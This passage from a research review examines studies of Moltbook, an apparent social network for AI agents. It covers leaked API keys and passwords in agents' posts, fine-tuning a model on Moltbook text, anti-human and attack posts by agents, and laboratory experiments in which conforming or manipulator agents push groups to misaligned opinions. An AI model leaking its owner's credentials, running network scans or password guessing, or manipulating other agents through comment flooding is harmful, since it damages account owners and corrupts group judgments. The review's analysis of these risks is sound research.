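Leaked credentials could do more damage than rude posts, because anyone who finds a working password or API key can use the account it belongs to. Three teams used pattern matching to search for leaked credentials.

| Source | Texts searched | API keys | Passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | 572 | no figure |
| Brach and colleagues | 2,663,967 titles, posts and comments | 48 | 140 |
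| Zerhoudi and colleagues | about 8 million posts and comments | 26 | 67 |

(The 26 keys include tokens for four named services, such as GitHub.)

The smallest collection has the most matches, so the counts depend mainly on how each team searched. Brach and colleagues count whatever follows the word "password" and any string that begins with "sk-" and continues for at least 20 characters. Both rules would match an invented example in a tutorial. Brach and colleagues also found seven apparent seed phrases, which are series of 12 or more words that give full control of a cryptocurrency wallet.

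Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the keys where they could and confirmed none as valid. Some keys were already several days old by then, so their owners may have cancelled them, and many passwords appeared with no sign of which account they belonged to. Agents therefore probably leaked working credentials in their posts, but this has not been proven. A much larger exposure, of about 1.5 million API keys, came from Moltbook's unsecured database, not from anything the agents wrote.

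A leak would be evidence of carelessness rather than hostility, but an agent that publishes its owner's password can do harm without any intent to.

### Training a model on Moltbook posts

Moltbook's text could also do harm later if developers collect it from the web and train new models on it. Brach and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on the titles and texts of about 232,000 posts. They trained it at three strengths, ranging from one pass through the data to three, with more adjustable parameters at each strength. As a control, they trained the same model in the same way on an equal number of Reddit texts.

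They then measured truthfulness and alignment. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of questions for which the model favours the one true answer. For alignment, another model, DeepSeek-3.2, rated the answers to a set of probing questions on a scale up to 100.

| Training data | Strength | TruthfulQA | Alignment |
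|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6 | 93.1 |
| Moltbook | Low | 23.1 | 90.6 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 21.2 | 80.0 |
| Moltbook | High | 18.7 | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9 | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Medium | 21.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | High | 21.4 | 86.9 |

Truthfulness fell from 0.366 to 0.187 in the model trained on agents' writing, but Reddit text, used as a control, caused a similar fall, to 0.214 at the same strength. The drop is therefore not proof that agents' writing in particular corrupts a model. At low strength, the model trained on Reddit was the less truthful of the two. Brach and colleagues conclude that training on social media text in general reduces truthfulness. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because any large body of unedited text might have the same effect on a model already trained to answer questions. Training a third version on other text, such as encyclopedia articles,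 would test this.

The alignment results are even less clear. Brach and colleagues write that training on Moltbook lowered the score to between 70 and 80, but their lowest figure for Moltbook is 80.0, and at high strength the score is almost back to the original 93.1. The 80.0 has a margin of error of 15.3 points either way, so it may not differ from the original score. On these measures, training on Moltbook looks about as risky as training on Reddit. The result covers one model and one truthfulness test, and it is not evidence about the alignment of the agents that wrote the posts.

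### Do hostile posts reveal hostile aims?

The alarming argument also moves from words to aims:

1. Some agents state hostile aims or demand autonomy.
2. An agent that states an aim has it.
3. So some agents are hostile or want autonomy.

Some agents do write anti-human posts, but these make up less than 1% of the total even by generous keyword counts. Selective sharing makes them look more common than they are.

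The assumption that an agent means what it writes is weak. A language model can write in character as a prophet or a rebellious machine, and Moltbook gives it many such characters to imitate. An agent that preaches about Crustafarianism's lobster god probably has no religious convictions. Zhang and colleagues say the anti-human posts are often satirical. An agent's owner may also have asked for a manifesto or written it. *Let There Be Claws* notes that checks on whether an agent or a person ran an account were weak or absent.

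Neither friendly nor hostile posts are a reliable guide to agents' aims. Anyone who accepts the hostile posts as sincere should also accept the friendly ones, and would then have to conclude that most agents that express a view are friendly, because pro-human keywords are far more common on Moltbook than anti-human ones.

The possibility that agents are role-playing is only partly reassuring. Eight of the attack posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues grouped combine network scanning and password guessing with radical political justifications. If an agent ran those commands while playing a revolutionary, it would do the same damage as if it were sincere. Better evidence that an agent has an aim would be that it pursues the aim under different instructions, in its actions as well as its posts, and even when this makes it worse at its assigned task. Collecting that evidence requires the agent's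 instructions and a log of the commands it ran, which a crawler can't get from a forum.

### Conformity in controlled experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can control what agents see, which nobody has done on Moltbook. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested whether a group can settle on an opinion that its members wouldn't otherwise favour. They gave groups of agents, typically 50, a choice between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw all the others' current opinions and chose which one to support. The agents had no memory and gave no arguments. The researchers used nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions.

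They describe the state of the group by

*m* = (*N*<sub>A</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>) / *N*

which is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 for an even split. The probability that an agent chooses A is close to

P(*m*) = ½ × (tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1)

where *β* is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own preference, positive if it favours A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

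With invented values of *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 69% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, *m* is −0.8 and the same agent chooses A only 8% of the time. The group then stays at about 94% for B, although each member leans towards A when the group is balanced. This can happen only if *β* is above 1 and the preference is weak enough:

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) × arctanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

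For *β* = 2 the limit is about 0.27. With a stronger preference for A, the group would always return to A.

Both outcomes occurred with real models. Groups running on Gemma 3 27B preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split, but virtually all of them settled on "biological sex classification" when 45 of 50 agents began with it. Between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always returned to "renewable energy", however they started. By the formula, a group could get trapped in the opinion it less prefers on more than 60% of the opinion pairs if it runs on Gemma, and on about 30% if it runs on GPT-5 mini.

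Agents that never change their minds can also push a group from one opinion to the other. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 such agents to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept the new opinion. They describe the number of manipulators needed as small, but these 35 made up 41% of the enlarged group. In some cases fewer than 10% were enough, while on renewable energy even 225 manipulators had no lasting effect.

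In the paper's title, "misalignment" means that a group settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split, whether or not that is harmful. The pairs of options include tea and coffee, so a group of tea-preferring agents that settles on coffee counts as misaligned. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and some are quite small. De Marzo and colleagues expect more capable models to conform even more, citing their earlier work.

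Agents can also agree without influencing each other. In the search game in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, the language-model players tended to start from the same place. Agents on Moltbook that share a model may likewise agree without having read each other's posts.

The experiment shows how well-behaved agents can produce a bad result together, which counting toxic posts would not predict. It also gives a reason to care about comment flooding, because an agent responds to the opinions it sees rather than to the true balance of opinion, so one account that posts a thousand comments could pass for a majority.

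The groups in the experiment stayed stuck because every agent saw the whole group's opinions each time it chose, which kept reinforcing the majority. On Moltbook, however, most posts drop out of sight within hours. That may be why *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found little lasting change in agents' posts, even though language models readily follow a majority they can see.
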